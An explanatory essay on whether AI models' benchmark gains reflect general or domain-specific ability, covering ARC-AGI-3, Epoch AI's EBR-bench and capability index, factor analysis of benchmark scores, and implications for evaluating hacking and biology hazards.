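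To make prior knowledge useless, the designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and allowed only ideas that they expect everyone to have, such as that objects persist and can collide. They also compared the games with one another. Two games were probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Only 25 games are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately use different mechanics, so practice on imitations of the public games should help less than it did with the earlier tests.

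Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games refers to this threshold, not to what a typical person can do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

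The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level that a model completes, it gets

level score = min(1.15, *h* ÷ *a*)²

where *a* is the number of actions it took and *h* is the number taken by a middling person among those who completed the level. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one-fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

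When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. These scores are so low partly because of the scoring formula. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, just inside that limit, would score (1/5)² × 1/15, or about 0.27%. The early models may therefore have been completing a few introductory levels, which even random play sometimes does. In spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported similar scores for newer models, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%.

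Scores then rose sharply. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 99.9% for that model in September. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November. GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It took notes on objects, coordinates and rules in a shorthand it made up as it played, which looks more like working out a game than recognising one.

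That is strong evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar rules quickly, but it isn't conclusive, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company trained its models on games of this type once the format was public. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but points out that its games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike a company network defended by people.

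### Model or setup

The 99.9% and 100% scores came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup, which is the same for every developer. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes an ARC Prize figure of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write in its replies. The adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's scores at each level of reasoning effort:

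| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model did far better in the adapted setup with no extra reasoning than in the standard setup with maximum reasoning effort. In the standard setup, it also did better with no extra reasoning than with a little. This is probably because a model without hidden reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which it keeps.

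GPT-6 Astra needed memory features in its harness (the software around a model) to score as high as it did, but most of the difference between its score and GPT-5.6 Sol's must come from the models themselves. OpenAI had already tried both memory features on Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra, with the same kind of help, scored 99.9% on harder games. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the harness, but a harness that supplied the generality should do the same for other models.

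The adapted setup also gives the model no information about the games. Some harnesses provide much more help. Researchers at Duke University built one around three public games, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a fourth game but left it at 0% on a fifth. ARC Prize takes this as evidence that such harnesses don't generalize to unseen games, although the result on the fourth game suggests that they sometimes do. But much of the skill behind the 97.1% score came from people who knew what ARC-AGI-3 games were like.

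The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defends the standard setup on the grounds that identical conditions make comparisons between models fair. OpenAI replies that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so removing that reasoning tests them under conditions they never face in use. If OpenAI is right, the standard setup tests models on an unfamiliar game while also withholding reasoning they are trained to use, and the missing 30 points could come from either.

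An attacker can switch on the same two settings as anyone else, so 100% is the relevant score for assessing danger. The ability is still fragile in one respect, because the score drops to 70.3% when the model has to decide for itself what to write down.

### A board game that few people have written about

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* avoids the expense of inventing 135 games by using an existing game that is too obscure for models to have learned much about. Earthborne Rangers is a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. A model plays the opening segment ten times, taking notes as it goes. Its score is the number of objectives it completes, out of 21, in the better of its last two attempts.

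EBR-bench excludes prior exposure less strictly than ARC-AGI-3 does, because the model gets the rulebook and the game resembles others that are well documented. The benchmark's advantage is that it measures learning over a much longer period, since one playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours.

Epoch AI measures that learning by comparing a model's score after eight practice games with its score when it gets only two games and has to do well immediately. As late as July 2026, this difference was close to zero or negative for the models it had tested. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice in one setting, and other leading models completed two or three more. Absolute scores have also risen. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have outscored the median of Epoch AI's human players and occasionally match the best of those players,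 who completed all 21 objectives.

The rules of the test have changed several times. An outside audit praised the game but criticised the memory arrangements. When Epoch AI changed these arrangements so that models summarised their history earlier, GPT-5.5's score rose by 13.3 percentage points and Claude Fable 5's fell by 11.9. Any single setting would therefore have understated one model's ability to learn.

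In September, Epoch AI banned a card that GPT-6 Astra had found it could use to skip most of the difficulties of travel and fatigue, which raised its score sharply. The best human player had found the same tactic. Epoch AI considered the tactic legitimate but wanted to measure all-round learning. It found that several other leading models scored about the same without the card.

Removing the card is reasonable for a test of learning, but an evaluator of dangerous capabilities might want it allowed. Much of hacking consists of finding the one feature that lets an attacker bypass all of the designers' defenses, and a test that removes such features once a model finds them would understate that ability. Epoch AI plans to keep running a version that allows the card, which should help.

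### Questions whose answers nobody has published

If no one has published the answer to a question, a model can't have learned it from public text. Open problems in mathematics are the clearest case. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. The same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup. The mathematical result was new, but the model had been trained on an enormous amount of mathematical text and, presumably, extensively on solving mathematical problems. So a model can produce a new answer even if its capability is quite narrow.

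OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) applies the idea to biology with a test called Bio-Probe. Turner (2026) quotes its design in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had obtained in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet shared publicly. The model reads about the experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the results support the hypothesis.

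This is a good way to rule out memorised answers, but 21 results are very few. Suppose a model favours the correct answer on 15 of them, or 71%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 89%, so the model might be doing no better than chance. It would need 16 to reach the usual standard of significance. Even that assumes the 21 results are independent, but they came from only seven people, and a model's scores on results from the same laboratory may well be correlated.

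A coin toss may also be the wrong comparison, because scientists tend to test hypotheses they expect to be true. If 14 of the 21 hypotheses had been supported, a model that always predicted success would have scored 67% without understanding anything. A fairer baseline would be the guesses of other biologists who read the same material.

A poor score would be just as hard to interpret. The model might lack biological judgement, the descriptions might leave out a detail the academics took for granted, or the experiments might have been too noisy for anyone to predict. A good score wouldn't show whether the model was reasoning generally or drawing on the thousands of similar experiments in its training data. OpenAI treats Bio-Probe as exploratory, which seems right.

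Other biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that its ability to come up with new ideas lags behind its knowledge. OpenAI asked two experts in pandemic science to test whether a version without safeguards would help someone invent a new biological threat. According to Turner, they found it had trouble combining known concepts into anything novel. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found the model highly capable on its biology benchmarks, though without a clear jump over earlier models. The experts' verdict is the opinion of two people, and OpenAI has withheld the details for safety reasons. But it is direct evidence about unfamiliar threats, which benchmark questions with known answers can't provide.

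### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

A model can succeed on unseen cases without having learned the principle behind them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) designed a test for this, the *inductive bias probe*, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the paths of planets in new solar systems very accurately. Kepler could also predict orbits well, but Newton explained them with a law of gravity that applies to cannonballs and tides too. The researchers wanted to know whether their model had learned such a law or could only predict orbits.

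The probe gives a trained model a small amount of data on a new task and tests how it fills in the rest. The new task depends on the state of the system, which for planets means their masses, positions and velocities. If the model has organised what it has learned around that state, it should treat two orbits alike when their states match and differently when they don't. Otherwise, its predictions will follow some other pattern.

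In the orbit experiment, the researchers trained the model further to predict the force on a planet, then searched for the simplest formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The recovered formulas looked nothing like this and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The model had apparently learned separate rules of thumb that worked for orbits. The researchers found a similar pattern in the board game Othello, where models tended to track which moves were legal rather than the full position on the board.

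This orbit-predicting ability is narrow by the behavioural criterion, even though the model would have scored nearly full marks on ordinary tests with unseen orbits. An evaluator could similarly mistake a narrow ability for a general one when a model breaks into one simulated network after another.

The finding has limits. A model trained only on orbits doesn't need to learn about forces, whereas people who learn physics also get textbooks, experiments and problems about falling objects. Several large language models also failed to recover the law when Vafa and colleagues gave them a related task, but these were models from 2025 and had to infer the law from a list of numbers in the prompt. The probe also requires the evaluator to know the true state in advance, which is easy for planets but much harder for social manipulation or laboratory work, where nobody could write down the correct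 variables.

### A model that knows nothing after 1911

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915 (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, 2026). The answer can't be in the training data, and the examiners know what it is.

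Success would be very strong evidence that the model can go beyond its training material. However, the model could build on earlier work. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry he would need for general relativity. So the test is more like the open problem in mathematics than an ARC-AGI-3 game, because it requires a new result in a field the model has read about.

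We would learn much less from a failure, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 would also have failed. The test is also hard to run because people had written far less by then. Researchers in Zurich have trained Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters and cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, mainly so historians can study how people of each period wrote and thought. These models were trained on 80 billion tokens, about a seventh of what O'Brien and colleagues used for their biology experiment. If such a model failed to derive relativity, the most likely reason would be that it was too small and trained on too little text to do any difficult physics.

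The examiners would also have to check that a successful model had not got the answer from its training data or from the questions. A scanned book from 1905 may carry a modern introduction, and a wrong date in a library catalogue could let a physics lecture from 1920 into the training data. A prompt that asks whether gravity might be a curvature of space and time gives the model the hardest step.

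## What benchmark scores across many models show

The experiments described so far each involved one or a few models, but public benchmark scores exist for hundreds. If the models that do best at mathematics also tend to do best at hacking, the two skills may depend on a shared ability, and an evaluator might be able to estimate a model's hacking ability from its mathematics scores. Developers already reason this way when they use general tests to judge whether a new model is more dangerous than an old one.

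### Correlation between benchmarks

A *correlation* is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. A *rank correlation* uses only the order of the models. If *n* models take two tests and there are no ties, it is

1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. Suppose five models come first, second, third, fourth and fifth in mathematics, and second, first, third, fifth and fourth in coding. Four of them have moved by one place, so Σd² is 4 and the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

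Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, calculated rank correlations for pairs of benchmarks that had at least five models in common. The median was 0.73. It also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median of 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (One sentence of its write-up swaps these two figures, but the rest of the text is consistent only with the order given here.) A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a benchmark from another category nearly as well as it predicts its rank on one from the same category.

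Individual correlations are unreliable with so few models. Two random orderings of five models would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The median of many pairs is more reliable, although the same models appear in many of the pairs. Epoch AI gives no separate figure for hacking or biology.

### Principal components and factor analysis

Ten benchmarks have 45 pairwise correlations, which is a lot to take in at once. *Principal component analysis* condenses them by finding the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. Researchers usually rescale every benchmark first, so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. The total variance of *K* benchmarks is then *K*. In the simplest case, every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation *r*, the first component weights them all equally, and its share of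 the total variance is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

With ten benchmarks and a correlation of 0.7, the first component's share of the variance is 73%. With no correlation it would be 10%, the same as every other component. A large first component therefore mostly reflects a high average correlation, and an evaluator shouldn't count it as separate evidence. The second component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variance as possible while being uncorrelated with the first.

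*Factor analysis* separates what the benchmarks share from what is peculiar to each. With a single factor, the equation is

score = λ × g + e

where *g* is a model's level on the general factor, λ (the *loading*) is how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor, and *e* is everything else, including measurement error. With rescaled scores, λ² is the fraction of the benchmark's variance that the factor explains. Two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. *AI Cartography* (2026) contrasts this equation with a rival in which every benchmark measures its own separate ability and all the correlations are zero. Correlations like Epoch AI's are hard to square with the rival.

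Psychologists developed these methods to study people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor to explain it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human test scores. Burnell and colleagues applied factor analysis to language models in 2023. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac analyzed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that, according to Krakauer, explained about 66% of the variance. They preferred to call this factor "achievement" rather than intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge and they found little evidence of an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

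Later analyses also found one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) examined 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Every loading was above 0.76, so the factor explained more than half of the variance on each benchmark. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which covers recent leading models, found that the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a lower share, about half, for benchmarks created since 2023.

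These percentages aren't directly comparable, because each depends on which models and benchmarks the researchers included. Epoch AI also filled many gaps in its data with estimates from the five most similar models.

The number of factors depends partly on how researchers count them. All three of these analyses compared their results with random data of the same size, a check called *parallel analysis*, and the first two kept only one factor. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) used other rules on 60 models and 44 tasks and kept eight factors, including understanding long documents, answering questions in specialised fields, and graduate-level reasoning. Its tasks were also more varied and included legal contracts, summaries and casual dialogue. An evaluator who reads that "one factor explains model performance" therefore needs to know what the tests covered.

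### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the domain residual

If one number summarises most of a model's scores, an evaluator can use it to predict how well the model will do in a hazardous domain, then check whether it does better. Epoch AI publishes such a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had taken only a few of the benchmarks, but the researchers could put all the models on one scale because different models had taken some of the same benchmarks.

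The equation is

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A steep slope means that a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. A computer program finds the values of *a*, *C* and *D* that best reproduce the observed scores. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. By November 2026 the record was 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report for Claude Fable 5.2.

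To get from this equation to a domain residual, an evaluator solves it for the capability that would produce the observed score *p*:

domain level = D + ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ a

domain residual = domain level − C

In an invented example, a hacking benchmark has a slope of 0.12 and a difficulty of 155, and a model has a general index of 150. Then *a*(*C* − *D*) is 0.12 × −5, or −0.6, and the predicted score is 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.6), or 35%. If the model scores 70% instead, ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) is 0.85, and dividing by 0.12 gives 7. The model's hacking level is therefore about 155 + 7, or 162, and its residual is 162 − 150, or +12. This means it hacks as well as expected for a model 12 points higher on the general scale, which is more than half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

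A residual can be much less certain than it looks. If that hacking benchmark had only 40 tasks, the 95% interval for the score would run from about 56% to 84%, and the residual could be from about +7 to +19. Scores near the maximum are even less informative. On the same benchmark, a score of 99% implies a level of 193 and 97% implies 184, so one more mistake in 50 tasks lowers the implied level by 9 points.

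Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* reduces this problem by using at least two benchmarks per domain. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then finds the capability that best fits a model's scores in one domain. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a general index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, with domain scores of 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Its residuals are therefore +4 and −2. Claude Fable 5.1 has a lower general index, 164, but scores 167 in software engineering, a residual of +3. Ranking these two models by the general index alone would put them in the wrong order for software engineering.

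Hacking needs separate treatment because the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. For its Cyber ECI, Epoch AI added 34 of them and redid the whole fit. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses the Cyber ECI to compare GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on this measure, with earlier closed models. Epoch AI has also used it to examine the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. Residuals from the Cyber ECI need extra caution because the hacking level and the general index subtracted from it come from different fits.

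These residuals compare a model with other models. If every developer began training heavily on hacking tasks, every model's hacking score would rise, the estimated difficulty of the hacking benchmarks would fall, and the residuals wouldn't change much. Epoch AI warns that its domain indexes can't show whether mathematics or software skill is improving faster than general capability, because it scales them all to rise at the same pace. So a large positive residual is a reason to suspect something specific to the domain, but a residual of zero doesn't mean the skill came from general ability.

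### A single ability or many separate investments

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which models would have similar scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many independent abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately, which they do because customers want models that are good at many things.

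A developer's models could score 20%, 40% and 60% on mathematics in three successive years, and the same on hacking and virology. One improvement each year might have raised all three scores (a deep world), or three teams might each have bought training data for their own subject and happened to progress at the same speed (a contingent world). In both cases, the correlation between every pair of subjects is 1. No statistical analysis of these scores could show which explanation is correct.

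If the developer closed its virology team, virology scores would keep rising with everything else in a deep world but stall in a contingent one. In a deep world, a developer therefore couldn't avoid creating a biological hazard just by staying out of biology. The training criterion would classify virology as general in a deep world and domain-specific in a contingent one. Under the behavioural criterion, the difference would appear on tasks that no team had prepared for.

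Epoch AI's second principal component offers a little evidence that skills need separate investment. It gives positive weights to tests of office work, computer use and managing a simulated factory, and negative weights to video understanding, a visual physics test and the hardest mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all Claude models, while the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on making Claude good at agentic coding. It had not made a similar effort in advanced mathematics, and Claude was not exceptional there.

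The first component already accounts for overall ability, and the second describes strengths and weaknesses relative to it, so a negative weight here doesn't mean that Claude was bad at mathematics. The second component was only borderline significant compared with random data. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern. Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and several scored lower than predicted on a visual one, while Gemini models tended to show the reverse.

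The pattern has persisted in software but may be fading in mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within a point of their general index in mathematics, a smaller gap than for earlier models. Anthropic may have started to invest in mathematics, as the contingent explanation suggests, or practice at coding may have improved the models' mathematics.

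Experiments are better suited to this question, and the transfer experiments count against both extremes. Training a model on office tasks improved its software engineering, so not every skill needs its own training. But training does not always move all skills in the same direction, since training agents in an online shop usually made them worse at housework. The truth is somewhere between the two extremes, and the general factor does not show where.

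### Old models, new models and model size

Even the correlations could be misleading, because researchers often mix models from different years. For example, suppose one old model scores 20% in mathematics and 30% in coding, and another scores 30% in mathematics and 20% in coding. One new model scores 70% in mathematics and 80% in coding, and another scores 80% in mathematics and 70% in coding. Within each generation, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at coding, a correlation of −1. Across all four models, however, the ordinary correlation is +0.92, because the new models are better at both. An evaluator who relied on that figure to compare the two new models would wrongly expect the one that is better at mathematics to be better at coding too.

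Epoch AI acknowledges this problem. One benchmark in its data covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those of other tests.

Krakauer measured how much of the general factor remains after removing the effect of progress over time. Among 19 models that had taken the same five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance in scores. For each benchmark, Krakauer then fitted a straight line to scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below it. The first component still accounted for 77% of the variance in these differences, and all ten correlations between benchmarks were positive, with an average of 0.71. Models that were unusually good at one benchmark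 for their release date tended to be unusually good at the others too, so progress over time explains only part of the general factor.

Nineteen models is a small sample, and the correction does not account for model size. Companies often release a small model and a large one at the same time, and the large one usually does better on everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied results from a public leaderboard of language models and concluded that the dominant factor was apparently a proxy for model size. An alternative analysis that explicitly included size did not produce this dominant factor. It also predicted scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately than an existing method that estimates capabilities from principal components.

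The factor can still be useful despite this. If making a model larger improves its mathematics, coding and knowledge of viruses, then size is a common cause of ability in all three, and an evaluator should expect a much larger model to be more dangerous in several domains. But this helps little in comparing two models of similar size, where the difference may come from which abilities each developer chose to train.

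### Benchmarks that developers aim for

Psychologists can give people a test they have never prepared for, but AI developers know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at and, as Krakauer notes, optimise for them. If a company prepares its next model for ten popular benchmarks, all ten scores will rise and the general factor will look stronger, whether or not the model has improved at anything else.

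Epoch AI proposes adding an unusual test that nobody has prepared for and checking whether its scores correlate with those on other benchmarks. It notes, however, that outsiders can't see the training data, so they don't know what is unusual for a model. Haznitrama and colleagues tried something similar using three psychological tests designed for people, which involve completing visual patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the average score on 11 ordinary benchmarks. This supports the idea that models have a general ability that extends beyond familiar benchmarks.

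Scores on the picture version of the pattern test, however, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the benchmark average, but 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, which also uses visual patterns. The 0.87 figure comes from just six models. If that correlation holds up, an evaluator could know a model's general level precisely and still have almost no idea how well it reasons about pictures.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the scale of the index. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the distances between models on the ECI depend on the curve in Epoch AI's equation, and that other curves can fit the scores just as well. The order of the models is much more reliable. The same essay finds a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECI values and their ranks, so a graph of ranks would look much like a graph of ECI values.

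Domain residuals are distances, so this objection applies to them. In the invented hacking example, replacing the logistic curve with a similarly scaled one derived from the normal distribution changes the model's hacking level, 162, by less than a point. But if the model had scored 99.9%, its level would be about 213 with the logistic curve and 199 with the other. An evaluator can usually trust the sign of a large residual, but can trust its size only when the score is well away from 0% and 100%.

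### Specialisation beneath the general factor

A general factor that accounts for 75% of the variance leaves 25% unexplained, which could include the difference between a model that can plan an attack and one that can't. Krakauer examined what remained on five benchmarks after removing the first component. Competition mathematics and hard science questions still had a correlation of 0.59, and school arithmetic and short programming tasks had one of 0.53. But arithmetic and hard science had a correlation of −0.80. Krakauer takes this as evidence of two groups of skills, reasoning and execution, under the general factor.

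The grouping is plausible, but the negative correlations are weaker evidence of a trade-off than they seem. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the first component, so removing it leaves each model with five scores that sum to roughly zero, and positive scores must be offset by negative ones. That alone produces an average correlation of about −1/4, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The pairs that remained positive are more informative. The correlation between mathematics and science was less stable than the rest, falling from 0.92 among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 0.13 among those from the following six months. Each group had at most eight models.

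Krakauer also suggests that the general factor is weakening as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released in the earliest period, 80% in the next, and 64% among those released from September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The last figure comes from four models, far too few to establish a trend.

*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) found a similar structure across academic subjects. Most subjects clustered closely around a general trait, but college mathematics, school mathematics and physics were clearly separate. This suggests that some subjects are more specialised than others, so a general score could be a good guide to a model's knowledge of history or law but a poor guide to its ability to calculate. An evaluator therefore needs to know which kind of subject a hazardous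 domain resembles.

### A factor is not a mechanism

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its users think it measures. A mathematics benchmark has it if high scores reflect mathematical skill rather than leaked answers or a knack for multiple-choice questions. Construct validity is also a concern for the general factor, which is a statistical summary of scores and may not correspond to anything inside the model.

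Psychologists have argued for a century about whether a general factor in test scores reflects a single general ability. Spearman thought of the factor as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson replied that scores would also correlate if each test drew on many small abilities and any two tests shared some of them. A test of reading a graph and a test of planning a journey might both need arithmetic, attention and memory for instructions, so their scores would correlate even without a single general ability. Krakauer therefore distinguishes between a factor that summarises test scores and one that causes them.

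An evaluator needs to settle this dispute if someone has changed how a model was trained, but not if she only wants to predict scores for ordinary models. The models in O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiment kept their general scores but were near chance on questions about bioweapons. Estimating their bioweapons scores from the general factor would have given badly wrong results, because the filtering had changed the usual relationship between the two. If a developer trained a model intensively on hacking, the general factor would instead underestimate its hacking ability.

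A large general factor doesn't show that the benchmarks predict anything beyond benchmark scores. *One Capability or Many?* tested the validity of economic benchmarks in two ways, one based on the structure of the scores and the other on prediction, and the two tests disagreed. A hacking benchmark could likewise correlate strongly with the general factor and still be a poor guide to real attacks. Some researchers start from the tasks instead of the correlations. The ADeLe method, for example, rates what each test item demands of a model.

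### Predicting hazard scores from general scores

*Safetywashing* (2024) provided early evidence on hazards by comparing models' general capability scores with their scores on safety benchmarks. Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability. Measures of weaponisation risk had a significant negative correlation with it. A higher score on a safety benchmark is meant to indicate a safer model, so the negative correlation presumably means that more capable models knew more that would be useful for making weapons. General capability was therefore informative about this hazard, at least for knowledge that a benchmark can test with questions.

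A correlation can be significant and still give poor predictions. If Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.68 between categories applied to hacking, a score in another category would explain 0.68², or 46%, of the variance in hacking scores. If hacking scores had a standard deviation of 20 points across models, the typical prediction error would be 20 × √(1 − 0.46), or about 15 points, and a 95% range would extend 29 points in each direction. A model with a predicted score of 50% could actually score 25% or 75%, which may be on opposite sides of a developer's threshold.

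An index that combines many benchmarks should do better. Epoch AI found rank correlations between the ECI and individual benchmarks of 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. A correlation of 0.90 would narrow the range to about 17 points in each direction. However, those benchmarks helped determine the index, so its correlation with a new benchmark would probably be weaker.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) examined which domains are most useful for predicting hacking. Instead of scores, the researchers used transcripts, the full records of how models solved tasks, and only from easy tasks that the models had solved correctly. For each task, a language model judged whether a new model's transcript or an older model's came from the more capable model. The researchers used these verdicts to estimate how well the new model would do on harder tasks. They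 tested this method on 16 models, most of them open-weight, both within a domain and from one domain to another.

The table gives the average squared error, so lower is better. For the first row, the researchers used no transcripts and assumed that each new model would match the average of the older ones.

| Transcripts used | Error in predicting hacking | Error in predicting coding |
|---|---|---|
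| None | 1.39 | 2.14 |
| Hacking | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Coding | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Science | 0.94 | 1.59 |
| Mathematics | 1.16 | 2.52 |

Coding transcripts predicted hacking almost as well as hacking transcripts did. Mathematics and science transcripts gave no significant improvement over using no transcripts. The typical error in predicting hacking, after taking square roots, was about 0.6 units with coding transcripts and 1.1 with mathematics transcripts. For scale, two models in the study, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-5.2, were 1.7 units apart in science.

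This fits the idea that hacking belongs to a wider skill at working step by step on a computer, which mathematics tests don't capture. Another possible explanation is that coding and hacking transcripts contain more evidence of ability than a worked answer to a physics question, because they show a model choosing commands, reading the results and recovering from mistakes. They also predicted mathematics and science performance about as well as transcripts from those subjects did. Mathematics and science transcripts gave no significant improvement even in their own subjects, so their failure to predict hacking is weak evidence that mathematical ability and hacking ability are separate.

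The researchers say that telling these explanations apart would require both step-by-step and question-and-answer tasks in the same subject. Biology would suit this, since an evaluator could compare ordinary questions about viruses with long exercises in planning and correcting an experiment. The study had no such exercises, so its results don't show whether coding transcripts would predict skill at laboratory planning as well as they predict hacking.

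Such predictions can also fail when a new type of model appears. The researchers repeated the exercise for models released in early 2025, using judges and reference models from late 2024. The judges underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units, and hiding the models' reasoning from the judges removed only about half of the squared error. An evaluator relying on these judges would have missed a large jump in ability when it happened.

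## Measured breadth and the legal definition of a general-purpose model

The results of a factor analysis depend on which models it includes, so an evaluator with one new model may prefer to measure its breadth without reference to others. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) introduced the most developed method for this, ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels). ADeLe rates each test question's demands in 18 respects, then finds the level of demand at which a model fails half the time. Some of the main AI laws apply only to models that are general enough, and four of ADeLe's creators have proposed using it to decide which models those are.

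### From rubrics to an ability profile

ADeLe starts with 18 rubrics, which are written scales for rating a question's demands. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover features that make a question harder without requiring more ability. *Volume* is how long a competent person would need to answer, and *atypicality* is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks, in tests or on the internet.

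Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above. In the knowledge rubrics, level 1 is roughly what people learn in elementary school and level 5 is what they learn in graduate school. The researchers tried to space the levels so that about a tenth as many people could answer questions at each level as at the level below.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing nearly 290,000 ratings. Fifteen language models then answered the questions. For each ability, the researchers plotted a model's success rate against the demand level, fitted a falling S-shaped curve, and defined the model's ability as the level at which success falls to 50%. At each level, they excluded questions that demanded a higher level of anything else. Otherwise, failing a question that needed level 2 reading and level 5 chemistry could make a model look like a poor reader.

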